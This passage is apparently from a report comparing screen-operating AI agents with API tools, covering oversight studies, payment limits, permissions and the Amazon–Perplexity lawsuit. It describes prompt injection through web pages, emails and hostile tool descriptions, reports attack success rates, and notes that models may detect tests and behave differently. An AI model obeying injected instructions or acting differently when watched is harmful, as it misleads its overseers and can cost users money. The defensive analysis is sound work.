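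Yang, Fan and Huang argue that if a program can check a finished spreadsheet or diagram, it can often make one too. This is a good reason to expect commands to cover many office tasks. But a verifier may count the shapes in a diagram without detecting that they overlap, so checking part of a result doesn't guarantee that commands can produce all of it. The researchers accept that an agent may still need the screen when a program doesn't expose its state, lacks suitable operations or produces results that can only be confirmed visually.

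Their procedure requires thorough tests. A test should open the exported document, examine the pixels of an image or measure the length of a video, not just confirm that the command finished without an error. Even so, the original commands reliably covered only 37.6% of the checks in *GUI vs. CLI*. A builder can test every command it wrote and still omit one that users need.

Automatic tool-making therefore weakens the main argument against custom tools, that people must write one for every program, but much of the work shifts to deciding what the tools should do and checking that they do it. Suppose an engineer spends $30 of working time checking each of 73 generated functions. Checking would cost $2,190, so even if the model wrote the functions for only $100, the total would be higher than the original $2,000. On the other hand, engineers can rerun a good set of tests after every update,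 and one checked function can serve thousands of runs. A screen agent chooses its clicks afresh each time, so one successful run is weaker evidence that the next will be right.

### When the software changes

A redesigned screen and a changed API require different kinds of upkeep. A computer-use agent looks at the screen on every run, so it can search for a moved button without an engineer's help. The search may take extra steps, though, which add to the cost of every later run. A stored routine is more fragile because it depends on particular elements. PreAct can detect that one is missing, return control to the agent and record a new routine. Li did not test PreAct on a major redesign, and removing the checks from replays made little difference on short phone tasks where the screen rarely changed unexpectedly.

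If an API's owner renames a required argument, every call that uses the old name may fail until someone updates the tool. The error is easy to notice, and one repair fixes all later runs. A change in what the returned data means is more dangerous because the calls still succeed. If a service starts returning prices in cents instead of dollars, an agent may report amounts 100 times too high. Tests with known answers can catch this if somebody runs them after the change.

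Sometimes the company that runs a service maintains the tool, so the agent's developer doesn't have to. Google maintains the MCP server for its own calendar and can update it together with the underlying API. An outsider who has written a tool for the same service has to follow Google's changes. Updates can also make tools better, as they did for agents using QGIS, but the outsider can't control when they come or what they break.

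If the owner withdraws the API, the tool may be impossible to repair. For example, ignoring upkeep and checking, if the API disappeared after 1,000 tasks, a $2,000 tool would have recovered only $800 of its cost, while a $100 tool would have saved $700 more than it cost. Cheap tool-making is most useful in this situation, because a company can afford a tool that may last only a few months. The company can also keep a computer-use agent as a fallback, as long as the software still has a graphical interface and the agent has permission to use it.

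## Which interface people can supervise and restrict

A company that keeps a computer-use agent as a fallback for its tools has to supervise both. This oversight includes at least three separate jobs: seeing what the agent does, limiting what it can do, and keeping it from obeying instructions that a stranger has put in an email or on a web page.

Doing one of these well doesn't guarantee the others. A manager who watches every click may see a payment go to the wrong supplier and still be too slow to stop it. A 500-euro payment limit applies even when nobody is watching, but a deceived agent can still send 480 euros to a thief.

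### Watching the agent work

Zhang and colleagues consider a GUI agent's actions more visible to users than an API agent's. An API agent usually works out of sight, so the user sees the outcome but not which functions the agent called. A GUI agent opens the same pages and fills in the same boxes a person would. An accountant who could not read an API request would still notice the agent opening the wrong supplier's page, and could take over the mouse to correct it.

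That advantage depends on somebody watching at the time. Someone reading the log later needs the preceding screenshot to tell whether an entry such as `left_click [512, 742]` opened a browser or deleted a folder. Anthropic therefore advises developers to log a screenshot at every step and to draw the model's clicks onto the screenshots when they investigate a failure. The screenshots also capture whatever else was on the screen, such as a colleague's message, so developers who store them have more private information to protect.

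Structured calls are easier to review later than screenshots. The `create_event` record contains the meeting's title, date and time, so an auditor could search a year of these records for every meeting outside working hours. A person or another model would have to read every screenshot to do the same search.

The record of a call may not show its effect, though. When ServiceNow's API reported success for a change of identity that had not happened, the log would have looked normal. To confirm the effect, the harness has to read the result back from the application, as StateAct's checker did. Ordinary users may also not understand a raw request, but that is easier to fix because the arguments have names. A program can turn them into a sentence like "Create 'LLM Agent' on Monday 8 March, 4 to 5 PM". To describe a click this way, it would have to interpret a screenshot.

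Screen agents have also become less visible since Zhang and colleagues wrote. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an agent that operates programs in an isolated background window, leaving the user's screen and cursor free. The user can follow each step in a live preview and pause the agent at any time, but a user who is doing other work, as the background window is meant to allow, isn't watching the preview.

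Constant watching would also use up much of the time the agent saves. On short OSWorld tasks, the fastest agents are only slightly quicker than people, so someone who watched throughout would gain very little. Agents save more time on long tasks, but the person has to concentrate for 15 minutes or more, even though most of the steps are fine.

An agent that groups its actions can also click, type and submit a form between two screenshots. Unless the harness takes extra screenshots, the log doesn't show the steps in between. Screenshots don't show why the agent chose its actions either, and Anthropic's current computer-use models omit the text of their reasoning by default, although developers can request a summary.

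### How often people notice errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes when they have plenty of information about its work. The study used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays the live browser, stored screenshots and a written account of each action. It also asks for approval before doing anything irreversible. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, each ran three tasks at once.

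The people and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

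The failed pizza order shows that the screen is useful and that people easily overlook it. The participant wanted pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's written log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

In a second study, twelve people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary, each linked to marked screenshots: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. They also took longest with the checklist, about nine minutes. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks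 may explain some of the difference.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This weakens the argument that visible steps make an agent easier to supervise, because a sensible series of steps can contain one wrong assumption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around requirements and assumptions and tested it in a final study with twelve people. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

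Text doesn't solve the problem either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six small programming tasks each. They set up the agent to write correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed a set of checks in two, and code that passed the checks but had a hidden defect in two. Participants could read every line, run the code with their own examples and question the agent. They knew the checks covered only basic functions.

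The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill in the programming language helped (beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%), but experience with agents did not.

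The two studies used different kinds of work, so they can't show which interface makes errors easier to notice. Both suggest that people need something to direct their attention. Participants readily recognised bad code when the checks failed. A developer can add such checks to a tool, so that both the user and the model see an error message. When an agent works through the screen, someone has to notice that an expected change did not appear.

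### A payment limit on a tool and on a screen

Suppose that a company lets an agent pay invoices, but no payment may exceed 500 euros. With a custom tool, the model might write this call:

```
pay_invoice
  recipient:  "Supplier 118"
  amount:     480.00
  currency:   "EUR"
```

Before it sends any money, the payment server can apply a simple check:

```
if currency != "EUR" or amount > 500:
    reject the payment
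```

The check gives the same result every time, even if the model has forgotten the rule or is following a stranger's instructions. A prompt asking the model not to spend more than 500 euros is much weaker, since forgotten requirements were one of the main causes of failure in *OSWorld 2.0*.

The company may still need more than one line of code. An agent could pay a 900-euro invoice in two parts of 450 euros. To prevent this kind of overspending, the server can keep a daily total. If *a*ₖ is the *k*th payment of the day and *D* is the daily limit, the server accepts the payment only when

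*a*ₖ ≤ 500 and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₖ ≤ *D*

The second condition limits the company's loss to *D* in a day, whereas without it *n* payments could cost up to 500*n* euros. The developer also has to cover every other tool that can move money, such as one that sets up a standing order.

A screen agent would fill in the supplier and amount on the bank's page and then request something like `left_click [1012, 655]`. This request has no amount in it. Anthropic's sample code for validating a click checks that the point lies within the display, which is equally true of the Pay button and the Cancel button. To enforce the limit, the harness would have to work out what the click will do and how much money it will send, and there are several ways to get this wrong:

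- The total may be on an earlier page, or further down than the screenshot reaches.
- A German page may write one thousand two hundred euros as "1.200", which a British reader would take for a little over one.
- The agent may submit the form by pressing Enter, so a rule about clicks on the Pay button would not apply.
- The page may change after the harness takes the screenshot.

An accessibility tree would help because it can give the harness the button's label and the total as text, but a button that sends money may be labelled only "Continue".

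The developer could instead have a second model check the screen before each payment. Suppose this model is wrong 2% of the time, both for payments within the limit and for those over it, and that 10 of 1,000 payments are over the limit. It would block nearly all of the 10, but also about 20 of the 990 permitted payments. About two out of three blocked payments would be false alarms, and somebody would have to review them.

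The best way to limit a screen agent's spending is to set the limit outside the screen, for example by giving the agent a payment card with a limit of 500 euros or a bank login that cannot approve more. The bank then enforces the limit however the agent submits the payment. Many companies already restrict employees this way. The screen agent also has to pass any identity check on the bank's website. Lù and colleagues warned that a tool with a powerful API key could skip such checks.

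### What a login allows

Without a restricted account, a computer-use agent can do everything the user's login allows. When a user signs in, the website gives the browser data that identifies the session, and the browser sends it with every later request. The website therefore treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. If someone signs in to email so that an agent can find one invoice, the agent can also forward messages, delete them or open the link in a password-reset email for another service.

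A tool can use a token with narrower permissions. For example, a calendar service can issue a token that lets a program read events but not change them, so if the model tries to delete a meeting, the service rejects the request. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can give each API function its own access rules and limit how often an agent may call it, whereas a GUI agent may accidentally reach a part of the program that deletes data or changes important settings.

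Developers can also restrict a screen agent, but less precisely. They can withhold any of the 17 actions in Anthropic's toolset, but these actions are only ways of using a mouse and keyboard, so an agent without the `type` action can still click Delete. In Google's Mac app, the user chooses which programs Gemini may open. The user can keep it out of a banking app entirely, but letting it open the email program also lets it send email.

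Narrow permissions can leave an agent without functions it needs, as happened with Bechard and colleagues' tool agents. Adding a general function for making any API request solved most of that problem and made the agents more successful, but it also made them harder to control because they were no longer restricted to a few chosen operations.

The shell is an even broader tool. It accepts a single argument, the command, which can be almost any program. To apply the payment rule to the text of a command, a developer would need code that works out what the command will do. The command might contact the bank directly, or run a script that the agent wrote earlier. The developer has to set limits outside the shell, by controlling which files the agent can read, which internet addresses it can reach and which tokens it holds. If the agent's only payment token has a limit of 500 euros, it can't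 get around that limit by writing a clever command.

### Following a stranger's instructions

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or email in the same prompt. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in the page or email so that the model will follow it as an instruction. Anthropic warned of this risk when it introduced computer use in October 2024.

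A screen agent may see many advertisements, comments and images from people the user has never heard of, while a tool that returns three fields from a company database gives a stranger fewer places to write. But a screenshot leaves out at least some text that a page's author has hidden from human readers, and an agent that reads the page's code may receive it. A tool for reading email also returns whatever the sender wrote, so access through an API doesn't make the text safe.

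Tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, provide the clearest comparison of settings. VentureBeat reported the results from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. In a coding environment, all 200 attacks on the model failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

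As with the Pass@3 scores, repeated attempts make at least one success more likely, even when each attempt has only a small chance. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance in every situation, 12 attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 90%. The actual figure after 200 attempts was lower, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

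These results are strong evidence that the same model can be far more vulnerable in one setting than another, but they don't isolate the effect of the interface. VentureBeat describes the coding environment as constrained, and Anthropic tests tool use, coding, computer use and browser use separately. Other coding agents may read bug reports and web pages written by strangers, so the coding result of zero doesn't apply to text interfaces in general.

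OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 support this caution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks through chat succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in material that an agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These hidden attacks can reach an agent through emails, web pages, files, code or tool results.

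Anthropic's newer models are more resistant to prompt injection. VentureBeat reports a 31% attack success rate against a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 before safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browser use improved more than any other area of agent safety.

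Even with a result of zero, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval) if the 129 scenarios were a random sample. But attackers don't choose at random, and will look for situations the tests missed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had acknowledged in December that developers might never fully solve prompt injection.

Safeguards can greatly change how often attacks on the same model succeed. Anthropic tested four older models in its browser extension against an attack program that could adapt over 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of all attacks that succeeded.

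| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the improved ones stopped at least four-fifths. The 57.1% for Opus 4.6 is the success rate after up to 200 attempts, so it is not comparable with these percentages. Even at a 1.4% success rate per attack, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about three-quarters of the time.

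Comparing companies is even harder. When VentureBeat compared four companies' published injection tests, only Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI reported one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through its connections to other services, and Google had published no results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI added the GPT-5.6 results in August 2026.

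A test's realism also affects its results. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of imitation websites on which Google tests the agent in its Chrome browser. The agent requests an ordinary address such as youtube.com, and a program inside the isolated system returns the imitation. Google chose this design because a model that sees an obviously artificial address may detect the test and behave differently, which would make a low attack rate less reassuring.

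Custom tools also let attackers reach the model through tool descriptions, a route that ordinary screens do not provide. An MCP host puts each tool's description in the model's prompt, so the author of a description controls part of what the model reads before it starts work. A dishonest author, or someone who has broken into an honest author's server, could include instructions unrelated to the tool. Users rarely see these descriptions, and a server can change them after a user has approved the server.

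Developers train models to use tool descriptions but to ignore commands in advertisements, so attack rates on web pages are a poor guide to the risk from hostile tool descriptions. A hostile description can also affect how the model uses other tools, since all the descriptions are in the same prompt. Developers can connect only to servers they trust, save a copy of each approved description, and ask the user to approve it again if it changes. If an agent uses an unfamiliar server, they can block its access to payments and private data.

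Permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. Suppose one agent falls for 2% of attacks and can transfer 50,000 euros, while another falls for half of them but can transfer only 500. If each successful attack takes the full amount, the average loss per attempted attack is 1,000 euros for the first agent and 250 for the second. Anthropic considers limiting the damage as important as preventing prompt injection.

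### Isolation, screening and approval

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Anthropic's sample software runs the desktop in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, so a mistake there is less likely to damage the user's computer. But the container doesn't isolate the user's online accounts, so an agent signed in to email can still send messages. Anthropic warns that giving an agent login details increases the risk from prompt injection.

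Anthropic also trains Claude to resist injections by placing hostile instructions in simulated pages and rewarding the model for refusing them. Separate classifiers scan the screenshots and other content that Claude receives for possible attacks. When they detect one, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. The classifiers run alongside the model and add almost no delay. As of May 2026, they covered Anthropic's official computer use tool but not screenshot and click tools that developers had written themselves.

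Anthropic recommends asking the user before an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as sending a message or making a purchase. It calls this the most effective single defence against prompt injection, however well the classifiers work. When an agent groups several actions in one response, the harness has to check before each one, because the same response can fill in a form and submit it.

Tools make it easier to get precise approvals. A window can show a payment's recipient and amount, and after the user agrees, the harness can send exactly those values. A person approving a click has to check the details in a screenshot and trust that the page won't change before the click. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study also wanted to suggest an alternative, rather than just answer yes or no, when Magentic-UI asked for approval.

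The main weakness of approvals is that people may stop reading the approval requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and participants described approving commands without examining them. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another described long exchanges of mostly "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked.

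The experiment also suggests that people don't stay alert for long after seeing a mistake. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. The paper's overall rate also implies 14 fixes, while the two groups total 13, and a difference of one matters in a group of 11.

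The experiment is only indirect evidence about approval fatigue, because the coding agent changed files without asking. It measured how well people checked finished work, not how their attention changed over dozens of approval requests. But it gives developers a reason to have agents ask for approval rarely.

A payment tool is fairly simple to supervise and restrict. A company could let payments up to 200 euros go through, require approval for those between 200 and 500, and reject anything larger. If 30 of 1,000 payments fall in the middle range, a person checks the recipient and amount for those 30. With a screen agent that has no restricted account, a model has to decide which clicks are important enough to need approval. If it asks too often, people may start approving without looking, and if it misses a payment, nobody can refuse it.

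## Who decides whether an agent may use a program

A company can set payment limits for its own agent, but it doesn't control the bank's software. The bank may not want outside agents in its system at all, and its power to keep them out depends on the interface they use.

To use an online service's API, an agent usually needs a key or token from the service's owner. The owner can charge for requests, limit their number, leave out functions or cancel the key. MCP doesn't change this, since an MCP server often works through the same API. A computer-use agent needs only a screen and somebody's account. In a browser that is already signed in, its requests look much like the customer's own, so it can use the website unless the owner recognises and blocks it.

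An account is still subject to the company's terms of use. According to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Amazon's conditions prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". It is debatable whether an agent that buys shoes for a customer is such a tool, but Amazon can argue that it is.

The owner has much less control over a program that runs entirely on the user's computer. Outsiders wrote commands for GIMP and Audacity without needing a key from anyone. Most disputes over access therefore concern online services.

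Owners can restrict the APIs they once offered freely, although supporters of custom tools sometimes present them as a way to cooperate with owners. In 2023, Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated his bill at about $20 million a year and closed the app. In 2025, Slack, a workplace chat service, restricted other companies' bulk copying of messages through its API, which affected AI products that search a company's chats.

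### From scripted clicks to screen agents

Companies automated on-screen work long before language models could read a screen. They used robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats a scripted series of clicks and keystrokes, often to copy data between programs that have no other connection. An insurer might use it to move claim numbers from an old system into a new one. The script finds each box by its position, by matching a small picture of it, or by its name in the program's description of the window.

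These scripts break easily when the screen changes. If an update adds a box at the top of a form, a script that finds fields by position may type the claim number into the date field. A script that finds fields by name survives that change but fails when a developer renames the field. A reminder to change a password can stop either kind of script. Companies that use RPA to automate screens without an API therefore have to monitor their scripts and repair them after updates.

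A language model can look for a box that has moved, but a script repeats the same steps with little compute and isn't affected by instructions in an email. When a control is missing, a script often stops with an error, while a model may improvise and finish the wrong task. PreAct combines the two by running a stored script while the screen looks as expected and calling the model when it doesn't.

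In April 2025, Microsoft added computer use to Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents. The Decoder's *Microsoft brings "Computer Use" for Copilot Studio* reports that Microsoft presented the feature as an evolution of RPA, for work such as data entry and invoice processing. The feature used the same OpenAI model as Operator, but it could control desktop programs as well as websites. Microsoft released it as an early research preview and ran the agents on its own infrastructure.

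Google followed in October 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a developer preview designed mainly for browsers rather than whole desktops. In March 2026, Anthropic let Claude control the desktop as a fallback for its other connections. The Decoder describes this as a research preview that worked only on Macs, in Claude Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic built it partly on technology from Vercept, a startup it had bought about four weeks earlier. OpenAI added screen control to Codex on the Mac in April.

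Google released its agent for the Mac in November 2026, only in English and only in the United States. Its suggested uses include filling in shipping quotes from PDF files, adjusting the colours of a batch of photographs, and preparing listings for resale sites.

The agents' makers chose these limits, and in Google's case the user also chooses which programs the agent may open. The owners of those programs have no comparable setting. This matters little when an office automates software it has licensed for its own staff, as most RPA customers do, but more when a consumer agent from one large company shops on another's website.

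Meta's Muse, a personal agent released in the United States in September 2026, is the clearest example. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, which relays a report by Fortune. That figure doesn't show how many of them bought anything with it. The two companies' chief executives each have an interest in their own account of how people shop. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called shopping Muse's main use, while Amazon's Andy Jassy said that few customers buy through outside agents because doing so is not yet better or more convenient than visiting the shop.

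### What owners and users stand to lose

Advertising gives Amazon a strong reason to care whether a person or an agent does the shopping. UA.News puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of the company's revenue. Sellers pay to appear near the top of search results because people notice those listings and sometimes buy from them. An agent told to find the cheapest suitable kettle can ignore them. Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the Comet browser, said during its dispute with Amazon that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

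Suppose a shop earns $3 on each order and another $2 from the advertisements the customer sees along the way. If 1,000 existing orders move to an agent that ignores advertisements, the shop loses $2,000 and needs about 667 new orders from the agent to replace it. If the agent's maker paid the shop $1 for every order the agent places, 250 new orders would be enough. If the shop instead paid the maker a commission of 50 cents on each of those orders, it would need 1,000 new ones.

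Companies therefore have reason to fight over who pays whom. Jassy has said that Amazon might admit outside agents if there is a fair exchange of value. Zuckerberg still expects Meta to receive a small commission on purchases.

Owners also want to keep their direct relationship with customers. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for shopping agents, told Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". If people start every purchase in Muse, Meta learns what they want and decides which shops they see, while Amazon fills the orders. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the recommendations it bases on a customer's past purchases.

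Jolyen notes in *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration* that Amazon could face complaints from customers and sellers when an outside agent orders the wrong product. The customer will probably ask Amazon for the refund, since Amazon took the money and sent the parcel. Agents that browse can also load many pages for one purchase, as they did in Steiner and colleagues' simulated shops. With an API, the shop's owner could at least charge for that traffic or limit it.

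Users could lose their choice of assistant. If an online shop admits only approved agents, its owner can favour its own assistant and block one that would have found a better price elsewhere. Agents that work through the screen can also use old systems whose owners will never build an API, such as a local council's booking page.

A user who lets an agent into an account has to trust the agent's maker as well as the website. In November 2026, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company in a proposed class action. They allege that Comet kept recording the addresses of the sites they visited after they had turned that collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. One had used Comet for online banking, and the other had used it to research a child custody case. No court has ruled on the allegations.

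### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant responds to a user's request for an item on Amazon by taking screenshots of the browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. This makes it a computer-use agent working inside the user's own browser.

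Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its shop. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and added a claim under a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had committed computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, and that this also broke Amazon's terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

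Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as the person it works for, so a customer's agent may enter that customer's Amazon account. On appeal, it also argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

On 9 March 2026, trial judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she found Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that the customers' permission did not change this. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's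 site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. The judge delayed the order for a week, and by 17 March the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals had paused it, so the ban had little or no time to take effect.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the reasoning:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and "whoever" means a person or a company.
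2. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon's computers.
3. The user's browser sent every request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers communicated with the browser and never directly with Amazon.
4. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not.

The third step decided the case and is the easiest to dispute. Perplexity's servers direct the browser, so Perplexity arguably causes each visit. The same court had earlier held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but the judges had focused on whether Facebook gave permission and assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers. The new panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers might have faced criminal liability for shopping with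 an AI browser.

The judges limited the ruling to this law and these facts. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A court could decide differently if an agent's browser ran on its maker's servers, because those servers would contact the shop directly, or if it found that a company did more to help its users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments on the same page that a provider might cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible.

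A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim can succeed even if a hacking claim has failed. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important appeal under the CFAA, but a trial court later found that the collection and hiQ's use of fake profiles had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Goldman suggests that Amazon could also bring claims against users, who are parties to the contract.

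Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

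At a hearing on the new complaint on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a federal judge had dismissed some of the claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Perplexity had released Comet for those devices in March, four months after Amazon first sued.

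As of December 2026, no injunction keeps Comet out of Amazon, and the lawsuit continues. The courts have not finally decided whether a shop can use its terms to ban a customer's agent.

### How a website recognises an agent

An owner who wants to keep agents out must first identify them. Every browser sends websites a short text called a user-agent string, which normally names the browser and its version. An agent can identify itself there, and the website can then admit it, block it or show it a different page. Websites can also publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors they allow. In November 2025, Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information, Modern Retail reported.

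Both methods depend on honesty, because any program can send Chrome's user-agent string and robots.txt is only a request. Comet and Chrome are both built on Chromium, an open-source browser, so their ordinary requests can look very similar. Perplexity declined to add a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that engineers began developing in 2025, makes an agent's declared identity hard to fake. It uses a pair of digital keys. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret, and anyone can read the public key.

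1. The operator publishes the public key at a known web address.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign details such as the website's name and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches those details.
4. The website decides whether to admit this operator's agents.

The agent sends the signed part of the request, *m*, with a signature σ = Sign(*k*ₚᵣᵢᵥₐₜₑ, *m*). Changing one character of *m* makes the signature check fail, and only someone with the private key can produce a valid σ for a new request. The expiry time limits how long a thief can reuse a stolen request.

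A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request, but not that a customer authorised the purchase or that the agent will behave well. A site also can't identify an agent by its missing signature, because most people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Signing works better for agents on a company's servers than for those in a user's browser, since an operator couldn't keep a private key secret if it put the same key on millions of computers.

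When visitors don't identify themselves as agents, websites look for signs of automation, such as very fast typing, unnaturally straight mouse movements or dozens of pages opened in a minute. They may then show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to confirm that the visitor is human, which might involve picking out the pictures that contain a bicycle. Current models can read such pictures, so the puzzle alone is a weak barrier. A site can instead send a code to the account holder's phone, but the account holder can pass it to the agent. A correct code therefore shows that the account holder agreed to the visit, but not whether a person or an agent is clicking.

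Guessing which visitors are agents also blocks some people. If agents make 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 daily visits, a detector that flags 95% of agent visits and 1% of human visits will block 950 agent visits and 990 human ones. People who use assistive software may be blocked more often, because they often move through a page in ways that look automated. The shop can reduce this harm by asking suspicious visitors for more proof before blocking them, though this slows their shopping.

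### Whether an agent must identify itself

Amazon says an agent must identify itself and accept a business's refusal. When it blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026, its spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which Amazon says operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing passwords or payment methods.

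There are good reasons for agents to disclose that they are agents. A shop that knows an agent is buying can detect stolen accounts more accurately, ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, and work out later who made a mistake. It can also slow down one faulty agent without making every customer pass a test.

Perplexity argues that an agent belongs with the user's other software. People don't have to tell a shop that they are using a screen reader or a program that fills in their address. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity holds that the agent inherits the user's permissions and that Amazon is acting as a gatekeeper. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court together with Mozilla and others, likewise argues that the users operate the tool.

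Neither comparison settles whether Comet should have to announce itself, because Comet has features of both an intermediary and a browser. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to its own customers, whereas Comet enters an account that the customer already has with Amazon. But a program that fills in an address doesn't normally send pictures of the page to another company, which then chooses the next click.

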